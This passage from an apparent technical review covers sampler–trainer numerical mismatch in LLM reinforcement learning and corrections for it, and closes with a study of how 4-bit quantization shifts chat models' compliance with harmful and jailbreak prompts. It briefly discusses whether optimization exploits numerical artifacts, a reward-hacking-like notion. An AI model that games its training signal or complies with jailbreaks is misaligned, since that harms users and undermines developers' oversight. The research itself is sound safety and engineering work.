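where clip holds the ratio within the given limits. If ε is 0.2, the trainer stops promoting a token once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and stops suppressing one once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

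The system can get the old probability, the denominator of r, in two ways. In recomputation, the trainer computes it from the finished response before the first update. In bypass, the sampler passes on the probability it used when it drew the token. If the sampler and trainer match exactly, both methods give the same value.

The earlier example with "so" and "thus" shows what changes if they don't match. Under recomputation, both ratios start at exactly 1, so the expected first update is still the full drift of −0.02, because the sampler's probabilities appear nowhere in the formula that the trainer uses. Under bypass, the denominators come from the sampler, so the ratios start at 0.60/0.58 = 1.034 and 0.40/0.42 = 0.952, and the expected update is

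0.58 × 1.034 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.952 × (−0.60) = 0

Bypass should therefore be safer. It was safer in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, but training with it still failed. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610 and was near zero by step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but did not reach zero.

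Recomputation fails much as the example suggests. Zhong and colleagues computed each token's contribution to the loss with both denominators. Using the trainer's denominator shifted the contributions of tokens with positive and negative advantages by different amounts, so the error skewed the loss and did not just add noise. Meanwhile, the usual measurements of KL divergence barely changed.

The failure of bypass needs another explanation. Clipping may be part of it, because it treats a numerical gap as if it were a change made by training. If the trainer's log-probability for a token is 1 nat below the sampler's, the ratio starts at 0.37, before any update. If the token has a negative advantage, clipping removes it from the update, as it would if training had already made the token much less likely. If the advantage is positive, the token gets only 37 percent of its normal weight. Bypass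 also doesn't correct for differences in how often the two copies would produce each prefix, and it improves the trainer's copy rather than the sampler's, which generates the text.

### Does the optimizer exploit rounding errors?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the bypass failure occurs because the optimizer exploits numerical artifacts in the trainer, an explanation that would matter more for alignment. An update would then raise the probability of a good token as computed by the trainer but not as computed by the sampler. The model would seem to improve in the trainer, which doesn't generate the model's outputs.

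To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B for ten steps on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. After the updates, they recomputed the log-probabilities of tokens in the earlier responses and checked whether each had moved in the direction of its advantage. With vLLM, 17.3 percent had moved the wrong way, compared with none with VeXact.

This is good evidence that mismatch distorts the effect of individual updates. But "exploits" implies that the optimizer finds and follows errors that favor its objective, and random errors could produce the same count. Suppose the intended changes and the rounding differences both follow bell curves centered on zero, and the rounding differences are typically k times as large. The measured change then has the wrong sign in a fraction arctan(k)/π of cases. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of the gap with a single update puts k between 0.65 and 0.96, which gives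 18 to 24 percent. That comparison comes from a larger model on a different task, so the agreement is only rough. Still, unbiased noise of a realistic size seems enough to explain the 17.3 percent, and such noise would largely cancel over many steps.

The count of zero under exact matching is also puzzling. Two responses to the same problem often begin with the same word. If one response is right and the other is wrong, that word has a positive advantage in the first and a negative advantage in the second, but its probability cannot both rise and fall. Either the sample contained no such pairs or the count left them out. Tokens also share weights, so an update that moves most of their probabilities in the right direction can move a few in the wrong direction, even with perfect arithmetic.

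If training were instead exploiting the mismatch, the trainer's copy would gain expected reward on the same problems over many steps, while the sampler's copy would gain less or none. The "objective-level hacking" of Dong and colleagues is a more specific proposal because it identifies a term in the objective that updates could follow. However, they demonstrated its growth using token weights they had deliberately distorted.

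### Small changes that rescue a run

Ke and colleagues found evidence that the average size of the gap does not determine whether training fails. If it did, a modest reduction should only delay the failure, which is not what they saw. They first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, running the same code in eager or compiled mode, in all four combinations of sampler and trainer. Eager execution carries out operations one at a time and often rounds between them, while compiled execution fuses some of them and rounds later.

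| Sampler | Trainer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Compiled | stable |
| Eager | Eager | stable |
| Compiled | Eager | collapsed |
| Eager | Compiled | collapsed |

Training was stable when both programs ran in eager mode and when both ran in compiled mode. Eager mode rounds more often than compiled mode, so extra precision cannot explain the stability. The two programs in each pair still used different software, and a small numerical gap between them remained throughout.

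Ke and colleagues then looked for the part of the calculation responsible. vLLM runs compiled by default and the trainer runs eagerly, so they made the trainer keep certain intermediate values in 32 bits, as vLLM does. The most effective change was in rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes each token's position in the text by rotating its vectors through an angle that depends on that position, before attention compares them. Aligning the rounding in RoPE alone prevented collapse in all four models they trained and added at most about 2 percent to the trainer's computing time. They measured the gap between vLLM and the trainer in three of the models before training.

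| Model | Default gap (nats per token) | Gap with RoPE path aligned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 0.00051 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00074 | 0.00072 | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00038 | 0.00034 | 8.9% |

All three models collapsed with the default gap and trained stably with the slightly smaller one. Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed with a gap of 0.00038, while Qwen3-1.7B was stable at 0.00072, nearly twice as large. The average gap at the start is therefore a poor predictor of whether a run will fail.

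The Qwen3 runs made only one update per batch and recomputed the old probability in the trainer, so the ratio was exactly 1 at every update. Clipping and staleness therefore can't explain why some runs collapsed and others did not, which leaves numerical discrepancy as the difference between them.

Zhu and colleagues offer a clue to why removing an important error can leave the average almost unchanged. They took two exactly matching calculations and changed one number in the first layer, for one token, by a single rounding unit. On later tokens, the two calculations then differed by 69 to 91 percent as much as the ordinary sampler and trainer do. Attention and the choice of experts spread a tiny error until it reaches roughly the usual size. The average gap thus reflects how strongly a model amplifies errors more than how many errors go in. (Their model was a mixture-of-experts one and Ke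 and colleagues' models were dense, so the amplification may be weaker in the latter.)

It is still uncertain why some gaps harm training while others of the same size do not. One possible explanation is that their errors differ in direction. Rounding errors may fail to cancel, as in Qiu and Yao's GPT-2 study, if a calculation's numbers cluster at particular points between the values the number format can represent. Ke and colleagues found much stronger clustering at the three places where fusion moves the rounding than in the other signals they examined, but it was strongest in the sums that carry information from layer to layer, not in the RoPE path. They also did not test training with only one of the other two places aligned. Their experiments show that fixing the RoPE path is enough in these models, but do not show that it is the only fix or that the path's errors push in a constant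 direction.

Another possibility is that a few extreme tokens cause most of the harm. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media as tokens, traces many collapses to severe mismatch on just one or a few tokens in a response. The sampler could give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it as little as 0.01. That is a gap of 3.7 nats, but in a response of 5,000 tokens it would add only 0.0007 to the average gap per token. Responses containing such tokens became more common as the gradients grew and the model's entropy exploded, but this correlation doesn't show which came first.

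### FP16 and BF16

Qi and colleagues reduced the discrepancy by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16. With BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73 percent training accuracy in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. With FP16, training was stable and accuracy approached 100 percent. Several update rules that had performed very differently in BF16 performed almost identically in FP16, which suggests that much of the earlier difference came from how well each rule tolerated the mismatch.

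This comparison alone doesn't isolate the mismatch, because FP16 also makes the trainer's own calculation more exact. Qi and colleagues came closer to isolating it in another experiment, where they left the trainer in BF16 and raised only the sampler's precision. Training lasted longer as the sampler's precision rose, and with a 32-bit sampler it showed no sign of collapse. Since the trainer still used BF16, the coarseness of BF16 gradients cannot explain the original failure. The 32-bit sampler was almost three times slower, so it is an impractical fix.

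It also fits the finding that a training run can avoid failing even when much of the mismatch remains. If the sampler and trainer make independent errors of equal size, making the sampler perfectly precise only halves the mismatch level, because the trainer's errors remain.

Training was also more stable in FP16 for other models. In BF16, a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps, and a LoRA run collapsed after about 600, while the FP16 versions continued normally. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model also trained more stably in FP16 under three update rules. These runs show that the choice of format matters across a range of models and training methods, but unlike the experiment with the 32-bit sampler, they don't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the trainer's precision.

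### How far the result extends

Many of these experiments use a training set that Qi and colleagues designed as a stress test. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a mathematics collection 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them, so a lasting fall in accuracy suggests a fault in the method rather than the problems. However, at 64 problems per step, a run of 1,600 steps uses each problem about 70 times, so rounding may have longer to do damage than in ordinary training on a larger collection. The effect also occurs outside this set. Both 30-billion-parameter comparisons used a separate collection of about 17,000 problems, and Ke and colleagues repeated their rounding experiment on it with the same outcome.

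Few of the comparisons were repeated many times. Zhong and colleagues ran their small GRPO experiment with three random seeds and also tried a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and VeXact was the more stable sampler each time. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their 300-step conditions once. A single collapse could be chance, but the same pattern across several models, two large replications and different ways of removing the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

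Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematical reasoning tasks. In one exception, *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 0.6-billion-parameter model for writing shorter answers. They report that precision loss from BF16 prevented training from converging when the sampler ran in BF16 and the trainer in 32 bits. However, their system generated responses while training continued, so staleness may have contributed. Failure on such a simple reward still makes it less likely that the problem is specific to mathematical reasoning.

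Some runs with larger numerical errors did not fail. Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-parameter model trained for 800 steps without failing, using an uncorrected FP8 sampler, while Zhong and colleagues' model of the same size began to fail after 280 steps with an ordinary vLLM sampler. Their training recipes differed, and the recipe evidently affects how much error a run can tolerate. *Beyond Precision* finds that the mismatch depends on where training has taken the weights, and that smaller updates keep it down. On this account, rounding introduces the initial error and the optimizer moves the model toward weights that amplify it. VeXact prevents the failure by removing the rounding error, but a lower learning rate might also prevent it with the rounding error still present.

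## Do corrections restore the intended policy or only prevent collapse?

In short runs, the best corrections do more than prevent collapse. With an 8-bit sampler that receives new weights after every step, they produce a model about as close to the result of BF16 training as a second BF16 run is. When the sampler's weights are dozens of steps old, most corrections leave the model much further from the BF16 result, and the difference doesn't always show up in accuracy. The most careful measurements cover 40 training steps on one kind of number puzzle, so it is unknown how well the corrections work over thousands of steps or on behavior other than problem solving.

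A correction can keep the reward rising and still lead to a different policy from the one on-policy training would have produced, so testing whether it restores the intended policy requires measuring more than the reward.

### Reweighting tokens

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, k = p/q. At a single prefix, this is exact. If A(v) is the expected advantage after token v and s(v) is its score, then

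Σᵥ q(v) · [p(v)/q(v)] · A(v) · s(v) = Σᵥ p(v) · A(v) · s(v)

The sampler's probabilities cancel, which leaves the update that the trainer would have computed from its own tokens.

The difficulty is variance. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the sampler gives it 0.001. The token appears once in a thousand draws and then counts 100 times. Its average weight is right, but many batches miss it entirely, and it dominates others. The effective sample size measures how much information this costs. As a fraction of the batch, it is 1 divided by the average of k². If only one other token is possible, that average is

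0.001 × 100² + 0.999 × 0.901² = 10.8

so 1,000 tokens from the sampler are worth about 90 from the trainer. For "so" and "thus", whose ratios are 1.034 and 0.952, the loss is below 0.2 percent.

In mixture-of-experts models, the extreme cases are common enough to matter. Yu and colleagues measured logits and linked the largest differences to the choice of experts. They found that tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance of k in a trained model. They estimated that exact reweighting raised the upper bound on the random error of an update more than twentyfold.

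Most systems therefore use truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025. It replaces k with min(p/q, C), usually with C = 2. The cap limits the variance but allows some drift. In the example with the rare token, a constant reward of +1 gives a drift of −0.099 without correction and −0.088 with the cap, because the rare token gets a weight of 2 instead of 100. The cap never applies to "so" and "thus", so their drift disappears. Truncation corrects small disagreements between the two programs much better than large ones.

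Masking is stricter. The IcePop method gives a token no weight if its ratio falls outside an interval such as 0.5 to 5. This removes the rare token and leaves a drift of −0.090.

All of these methods correct the choice of the next token but not the prefix that led to it. Reweighting whole responses would correct both, but with the enormous variance seen in the distillation experiments. As a compromise, GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays near 1 even for long responses. Its usual clipping limits are tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If the system computes the ratios from the sampler's probabilities, a response with a typical BF16 gap of 0.0008 nats per token starts at about 0.9992, below the lower limit. If that response had a negative advantage, it would drop out of the update before training had changed the model.

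Numerical error can likewise trigger clipping rules designed for changes in the weights. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run at the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in which the KL divergence between sampler and trainer was about 0.013. Clipping discarded roughly 45 percent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the sampler and trainer matched exactly, clipping discarded nothing and training remained stable.

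### Adjusting the cap to the token

A fixed cap treats a ratio of 2 as equally suspicious on every token, but the same numerical error moves the ratio much more on an unlikely token than on a likely one. Yu and colleagues separate the two influences with log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Let ε be the trainer's log-odds for the token minus the sampler's:

ε = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]

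Then

k − 1 = (1 − p) · (exp(ε) − 1)

With ε = 0.5, the ratio is 1.58 if the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.006 if it gives 0.99. In the measurements, the spread of ε changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p ranged over six orders of magnitude, so a given value of ε is about equally unusual for any token.

Their method, calibrated importance sampling, puts the limit on ε. It caps exp(ε) at 1 + λ, which is the same as using the weight

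min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p))

With the default λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. It is looser than a fixed cap of 2 for probabilities below 0.565 and tighter above that. The method stops tightening the cap very close to p = 1, where the gap between the cap and 1 would be smaller than the precision of the stored log-probabilities.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three runs.

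| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncation at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Calibrated | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated method came first on all three models, but its lead over the next best was at most 0.7 points, which is similar to the spread between runs. Exact reweighting, the only unbiased rule for the next token, did worse than masking on all three. Variance evidently hurts performance more here than a moderate bias does.

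A badly chosen correction can also do more damage than the mismatch. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated method, yet average accuracy fell to 8.9 percent. When Yu and colleagues kept their cap but also raised very small ratios, accuracy fell to 6.0 percent. Setting every weight to 1, which applies no correction, gave 31.0 percent, so drift alone doesn't easily explain these low scores.

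These scores measure how much a model learns under each correction, not how close the resulting policy is to the one that on-policy training would have produced.

### Subtracting the drift

Score centering, the method that Marek and Ryabinin derived from their analysis of drift, adds a term instead of multiplying by one. It subtracts the sampler's average score at the prefix from the score of the sampled token:

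s̃(v) = s(v) − s̄

In the two-token example, s̄ is −0.02, so the scores of 0.40 and −0.60 become 0.42 and −0.58. With a constant reward, the expected update is

0.58 × 0.42 + 0.42 × (−0.58) = 0

The subtracted term depends only on the prefix, so a rare token can't make it explode.

Centering removes the drift but still weights the signal by the sampler's frequencies. If "so" earned 1 and "thus" earned 0, the expected update would be 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 with on-policy training and 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244 with centering, a harmless difference. Suppose instead that the reward depends on the rare token, which has a probability of 0.1 in the trainer and 0.001 in the sampler. The on-policy update is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the centered one is about 0.001 and truncation at 2 gives 0.0018. Both methods push in the right direction, but the model learns from that token at only 1 or 2 percent of the intended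 rate. Corrections can remove a spurious update more easily than they can make up for samples the sampler didn't draw.

The average score requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a Qwen3 model, storing these for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the 128 most probable tokens and fill in the rest with the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. In their own software, this added less than 1 percent to the running time. Li and colleagues, using vLLM, found that it raised generation time from 6.5 to 14.7 seconds per step. Without it, the whole step took about 50 seconds.

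Marek and Ryabinin tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with three increasingly coarse samplers. With the FP8 sampler, the uncorrected run reached 58 percent training accuracy, about the same as the corrected runs. When they reduced the KV cache to 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and truncation reached 51. With 8-bit integers for the weights and activations and 4-bit integers for the cache, score centering reached 30 percent, truncation reached 12, and every other method reached less than 5.

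The corrections clearly prevented collapse at the middle level, but the scores can't show whether they restored the policy. Training accuracy is the success rate of the sampler's responses, and a coarser sampler answers worse even with perfectly trained weights. The fall from 58 to 30 percent therefore combines the effects of worse training and a coarser sampler. The number of runs also varied, and many of the weaker methods had only one.

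Centering and reweighting can work together. The trainer first multiplies each score by a capped ratio w, then subtracts the sampler's average of the weighted score:

w(v) · s(v) − Σᵥ q(v) · w(v) · s(v)

This removes the drift that the cap would otherwise reintroduce. The combination did better than centering alone in tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose sampler received new weights only every 64 steps.

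### Replaying the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the sampler and trainer can use different experts (subsets of the model's weights) for the same token, and changing the token's weight in the update does not fix that. Routing replay addresses this by recording which experts the sampler used for each token in each layer and sending the token through the same ones in the trainer. *Adding DeepSeek V4 support* (2026), a guide for the widely used training framework verl, describes passing these records from the sampler to both the probability computation and the update. A weaker form replays only the trainer's own earlier choices, so that they stay fixed while the model's weights change.

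Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, argue that replay introduces a bias of its own. A layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

output = Σₑ gate(e) · Eₑ(input)

where Eₑ is the calculation that expert e performs and gate(e) is its weight. An expert outside the sum gets no direct update from that token. Replay therefore takes the lesson away from the experts that the trainer would have used and gives it to those that the sampler used.

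Replay updates the experts that the sampler chose, even where the trainer would have chosen others. Whether this counts as a bias depends on which copy training is supposed to improve. These are the wrong experts according to the trainer's own routing, but they produced the rewarded response, so replay is arguably better for the sampling copy.

Jin and colleagues keep the trainer's routing and instead drop the 8 percent of responses in which the two programs' use of experts differs most. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GRPO. With one update per batch, each run's best accuracy was as follows:

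| Correction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| Routing replay | 74.9 | 65.4 |
| Truncation | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Truncation and dropping responses | 78.5 | 72.4 |

Replay did not beat truncation in this test. However, a run's best score does not show whether the run later collapsed, and developers use replay largely for stability. The filter also misses some disagreements. It compares how often each expert appears in the whole response, so its score stays at zero if two tokens swap experts.

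Their analysis raises a more general problem for corrections based on probabilities, because equal probabilities don't guarantee equal updates. If two experts happen to give the same output for a token, choosing one instead of the other leaves every token probability unchanged. The importance ratio is then exactly 1, but the update still goes to different weights.

### Distance from on-policy training

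Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether corrections restore the intended policy. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps with several corrections, using both the FP8 sampler and a stale one that kept its initial weights throughout. They trained each configuration three times. For each resulting model, they computed the KL divergence from its on-policy counterpart on fixed prefixes that the initial model had written. They then divided this by the noise floor, the average KL divergence between two independent on-policy runs. Accuracy is the percentage of new puzzles that the trainer's copy solved.

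| Correction | FP8 sampler: distance | Accuracy | Stale sampler: distance | Accuracy | FP8 and stale: distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy reference | 1.00 | 46.5 | 1.00 | 46.5 | 1.00 | 46.5 |
| None | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 | 107 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2 | 4.50 | 20.9 | 3.91 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 28.1 | 18.4 |
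| Both | 1.11 | 46.0 | 2.10 | 32.0 | 2.61 | 30.5 |

With the FP8 sampler, every correction brought the model back to the noise floor, and score centering also recovered all of the lost accuracy. This is the best evidence that a correction can do more than prevent collapse. Li and colleagues also compared the corrected updates with on-policy updates on the same batches, and the remaining bias was no larger than the random variation between updates. This was true even though the two programs' log-probabilities for long responses differed by 8.9 nats, so a large gap over a whole response doesn't necessarily bias training.

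The reference runs used ordinary vLLM in BF16, which doesn't match the trainer exactly. The test therefore shows that corrections can undo the extra error from 8-bit rounding, but it doesn't show whether they can undo the ordinary BF16 error that made much longer runs collapse.

The distance also measures only the size of a difference, not its direction. KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift, so if every corrected run shifted in the same direction by half the typical distance between two independent runs, the measured distance would rise only from 1 to 1.25. The measured averages, each over three runs, range from 0.74 to 1.11 and can't rule out such a shift. For alignment, a small shift that recurs in every run could matter more than a larger random one, because averaging over repeated training runs would not remove it.

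### Why stale weights are harder to correct

The same corrections did much worse with the stale sampler. Li and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which any error that a correction leaves increases the next round's staleness, which they call policy lag. The numerical discrepancy stays steady, so subtracting its average effect is enough.

In on-policy training, a token that leads to bad answers becomes rarer as training lowers its probability, so the push against it weakens. A stale sampler still produces the token at the old rate. If training has cut the token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the sampler produces it four times as often as the current policy would. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying the token's update by the importance ratio, 0.25. Score centering lacks this correction, so training keeps pushing the token down too hard. After 20 steps with score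 centering, the average lag was −0.66 nats on tokens with a negative advantage and −0.37 on tokens with a positive one. With importance sampling, the two averages were about equal.

Importance sampling works only while the ratios stay moderate. On Qwen3-1.7B, its effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11. Its distance from on-policy training grew from 1.4 at step 10 to 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30.

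The effect of clipping depends on which old probability the system uses. If the trainer recomputes it just before each batch, the ratio covers only the changes made since then, so the clip doesn't account for the sampler being dozens of steps behind. The stale runs with this form of clipping ended at 699 times the noise floor, compared with 534 when Li and colleagues removed the clip.

Their own method, the discrepancy-lag correction, treats numerical discrepancy and lag separately. It subtracts the average effect of the discrepancy, clips the ratio that measures lag, and copies new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below half. On Qwen3-1.7B it needed one copy in 40 steps and ended at 0.6 times the noise floor. Its accuracy was 51.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for on-policy training.

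Without the copying, two of the three runs fell below the accuracy of the untrained model and wrote answers of only about 26 tokens, yet their measured distance from on-policy training stayed at the noise floor. The trainer had moved probability to tokens that the initial model almost never chose, after prefixes that the stale sampler didn't reach. The correction and the measurement both relied on text generated with the initial weights, so neither covered those prefixes. A low distance is therefore good evidence of a match with on-policy training only for the kind of text used to measure it.

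Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, because two models can solve almost the same share of puzzles while assigning very different probabilities to the text. In single runs on Qwen3-8B with a stale sampler, score centering ended at 89 times the noise floor with 51.4 percent accuracy, while importance sampling with centering ended at 2.9 times the noise floor with 51.8 percent. A developer who saw only the accuracies would conclude that both corrections had worked equally well.

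Most systems update the sampler more often than every 40 steps. In a more typical test, the 1.7-billion-parameter sampler received new weights after every step, but responses could come from weights up to four versions old. The uncorrected run ended at zero accuracy. Truncated importance sampling ended at 1.4 times the noise floor with 52.9 percent accuracy, and the discrepancy-lag correction ended at 1.2 times with 55.9 percent. On-policy training reached 56.8 percent. Corrections therefore come close to restoring the policy when staleness is modest, at least over 40 steps.

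### Corrections beside an exactly matching sampler

The BF16 reference in those tests had some numerical error itself. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* evaluates four corrections for GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B against a stricter reference called VeXact, a sampler that matches the training copy exactly.

The most successful corrections worked at both the token and the response level. The trainer first multiplied each token's GRPO term by a capped k, which in effect puts the sampler's probability in the denominator of GRPO's ratio. The system then summed a measure of mismatch over the whole response and discarded the response if the total was too high.

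For this total, Zhong and colleagues tried −log k, which lets opposite errors cancel, and k − 1 − log k, which is never negative. Two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.667 add up to 0 on the first measure and 0.167 on the second. The choice of measure made little difference. Basing the rejection on k mattered more. If the ratio also includes recent training updates, a response can be rejected merely because training has changed the model.

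The two-level combination followed VeXact's reward closely, while discarding responses without reweighting tokens did less well. This run was longer than the 40-step tests and compared the correction with a reference free of numerical mismatch. But the comparison covers only rewards, and the Qwen3-8B results show that runs with similar scores can still differ greatly. Zhong and colleagues also note that discarding responses may waste useful training signal, and that without an exact reference developers have little principled basis for setting the thresholds.

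Liu, Yao and colleagues report a similar match for FlashRL, their software for training with quantized samplers. With truncated importance sampling, training with a quantized sampler performed as well as training with a BF16 sampler that used the same correction, and better than training with a BF16 sampler that didn't. An uncorrected BF16 run is evidently also an imperfect stand-in for the intended policy.

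### Making the two programs identical

Exact matching removes the need to estimate a correction for rounding. If the sampler and trainer compute every probability identically, k is 1 for every token when their weights are the same, and the prefixes also come from the right distribution. The obstacle has been that exact matching is slow.

In 2025, the developers of vLLM and the trainer TorchTitan checked every kernel call in the forward pass of Qwen3-1.7B. They brought vLLM's fused operations into the trainer and wrote new code to compute gradients through them. The KL divergence between the two programs was then exactly zero, and the model reached a higher reward within 100 steps than it did with ordinary kernels. But training took 2.4 times as long, with generation and training alternating on one machine. Each program also kept its own copy of the model code, so a small edit to either copy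 could bring the mismatch back.

Jiang uses a written specification, which he calls an execution contract, to prevent such accidents. It lists every choice that affects rounding, such as the kernel, the precision of each sum and the order of additions, and software in both programs checks that they follow it. Long sums shared by several chips follow a fixed tree of additions, so the result doesn't depend on the number of chips. With a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average time per training step rose 25 percent, from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds. A small difference in log-probabilities between the two programs remained.

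Some architectures make matching harder. Linear attention, which summarizes earlier text in a running state, usually updates that state one token at a time during generation but processes whole chunks during training. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently. An earlier system used the token-by-token method for the forward pass in both programs, which slowed training by a factor of two to three on mathematics and about five on a terminal-agent task. Jiang instead computes the state at the start of every chunk, then runs the token-by-token calculation in all chunks at once. For one layer in the trainer, this took 1.43 times as long as the ordinary method, while the fully sequential method took 4.42 times as long.

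The slowdown can be smaller still. Shen and colleagues' exact matching for DeepSeek-V4-Flash cut generation speed by 8.7 percent. These figures come from different models and cover different parts of the work, so they don't give a single estimate of the slowdown. They do suggest that exact matching has become practical for some large models, whereas in 2025 it was mainly a research tool.

The benefit of exact matching may take time to appear. Jiang saw no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the matched and ordinary runs were almost indistinguishable for the first 120 steps. A developer who tested exact matching for a day and compared rewards might reasonably conclude that it wasn't worthwhile, but be wrong about a run of several hundred steps.

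Exact matching has limits that better kernels can't overcome. If the sampler rounds its weights to 8 bits and the trainer keeps 16, the two programs start from different numbers, and no order of additions will make their results agree. To match, the trainer has to adopt the sampler's rounding in its forward pass, as Gu and colleagues' method does. Even then, if the developer later serves the model in another format, the deployed model will differ numerically from the one used in training. Identical probabilities also don't make the gradients exact, because the trainer still rounds when it computes and applies the update. The GPT-2 failure that Qiu and Yao studied happened inside a single program.

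Staleness also remains, because exact matching sets the numerical discrepancy in Li and colleagues' split to zero but does not change the lag. It should make the lag easier to correct, though, because the sampler's recorded probability then equals the trainer's probability under the old weights. In the discrepancy-lag correction, recomputing that probability took about 54 seconds of each 113-second step on Qwen3-1.7B, whereas a matched system could read it from the record.

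## Does rounding shift safety behaviour?

Rounding a finished chat model to 4 bits can raise or lower the rate at which it refuses harmful requests, though some 4-bit versions show no change. Rounding to 8 bits usually leaves the refusal rate nearly unchanged. These results come from models that researchers quantized after training, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They are the most direct evidence on how a lower-precision sampling copy differs from the copy that a developer aligned.

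### Rounding error against noise of the same size

A 4-bit model differs from its original by a small error in almost every weight. If its refusal rate changes, refusal may be so fragile that any errors of that size would shift it the same way, or the change may depend on the particular errors that rounding makes. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested these explanations by giving models artificial errors of the same size and comparing the results.

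The study covers the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format rounds each weight to one of 16 values, with a separate scale for every 64 weights. The "forced start" test used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The model could then continue that reply or stop complying. The "free start" test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training, and the model wrote the whole reply itself. A second language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

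| Change in compliance after 4-bit rounding (percentage points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, and they go in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2 percent of the harmful replies instead of 18.0 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of the jailbreaks instead of 45.0 percent. The direction of the Qwen result is more certain than its size. When Kaya labeled a sample of those replies by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 33.

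The Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2 percent, up from 9.5 percent), though this result was exploratory. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

With 8-bit versions of the three models, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of the forced-start prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates stayed within 1.2 points of the originals. Random sampling changed more verdicts, with two sampled runs of the same 16-bit model disagreeing on 15 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. If a model refuses a prompt before quantization and answers it afterward, that is therefore weak evidence that quantization had an effect.

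To build the artificial errors, let W be a weight matrix and Q(W) its rounded version. The rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W

so the 4-bit model has weights W + E. The mirror-image control has weights W − E, which means every error keeps its size and changes sign. The shuffled controls move the errors around within each group of 64 weights, and the Gaussian controls replace them with random noise of the same total size in each row. Further versions use half or twice the real error.

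| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differs significantly from zero. The real rounding error from quantization shifted both models significantly more than this equal-sized noise did on average, so neither model responds to every disturbance in the same way.

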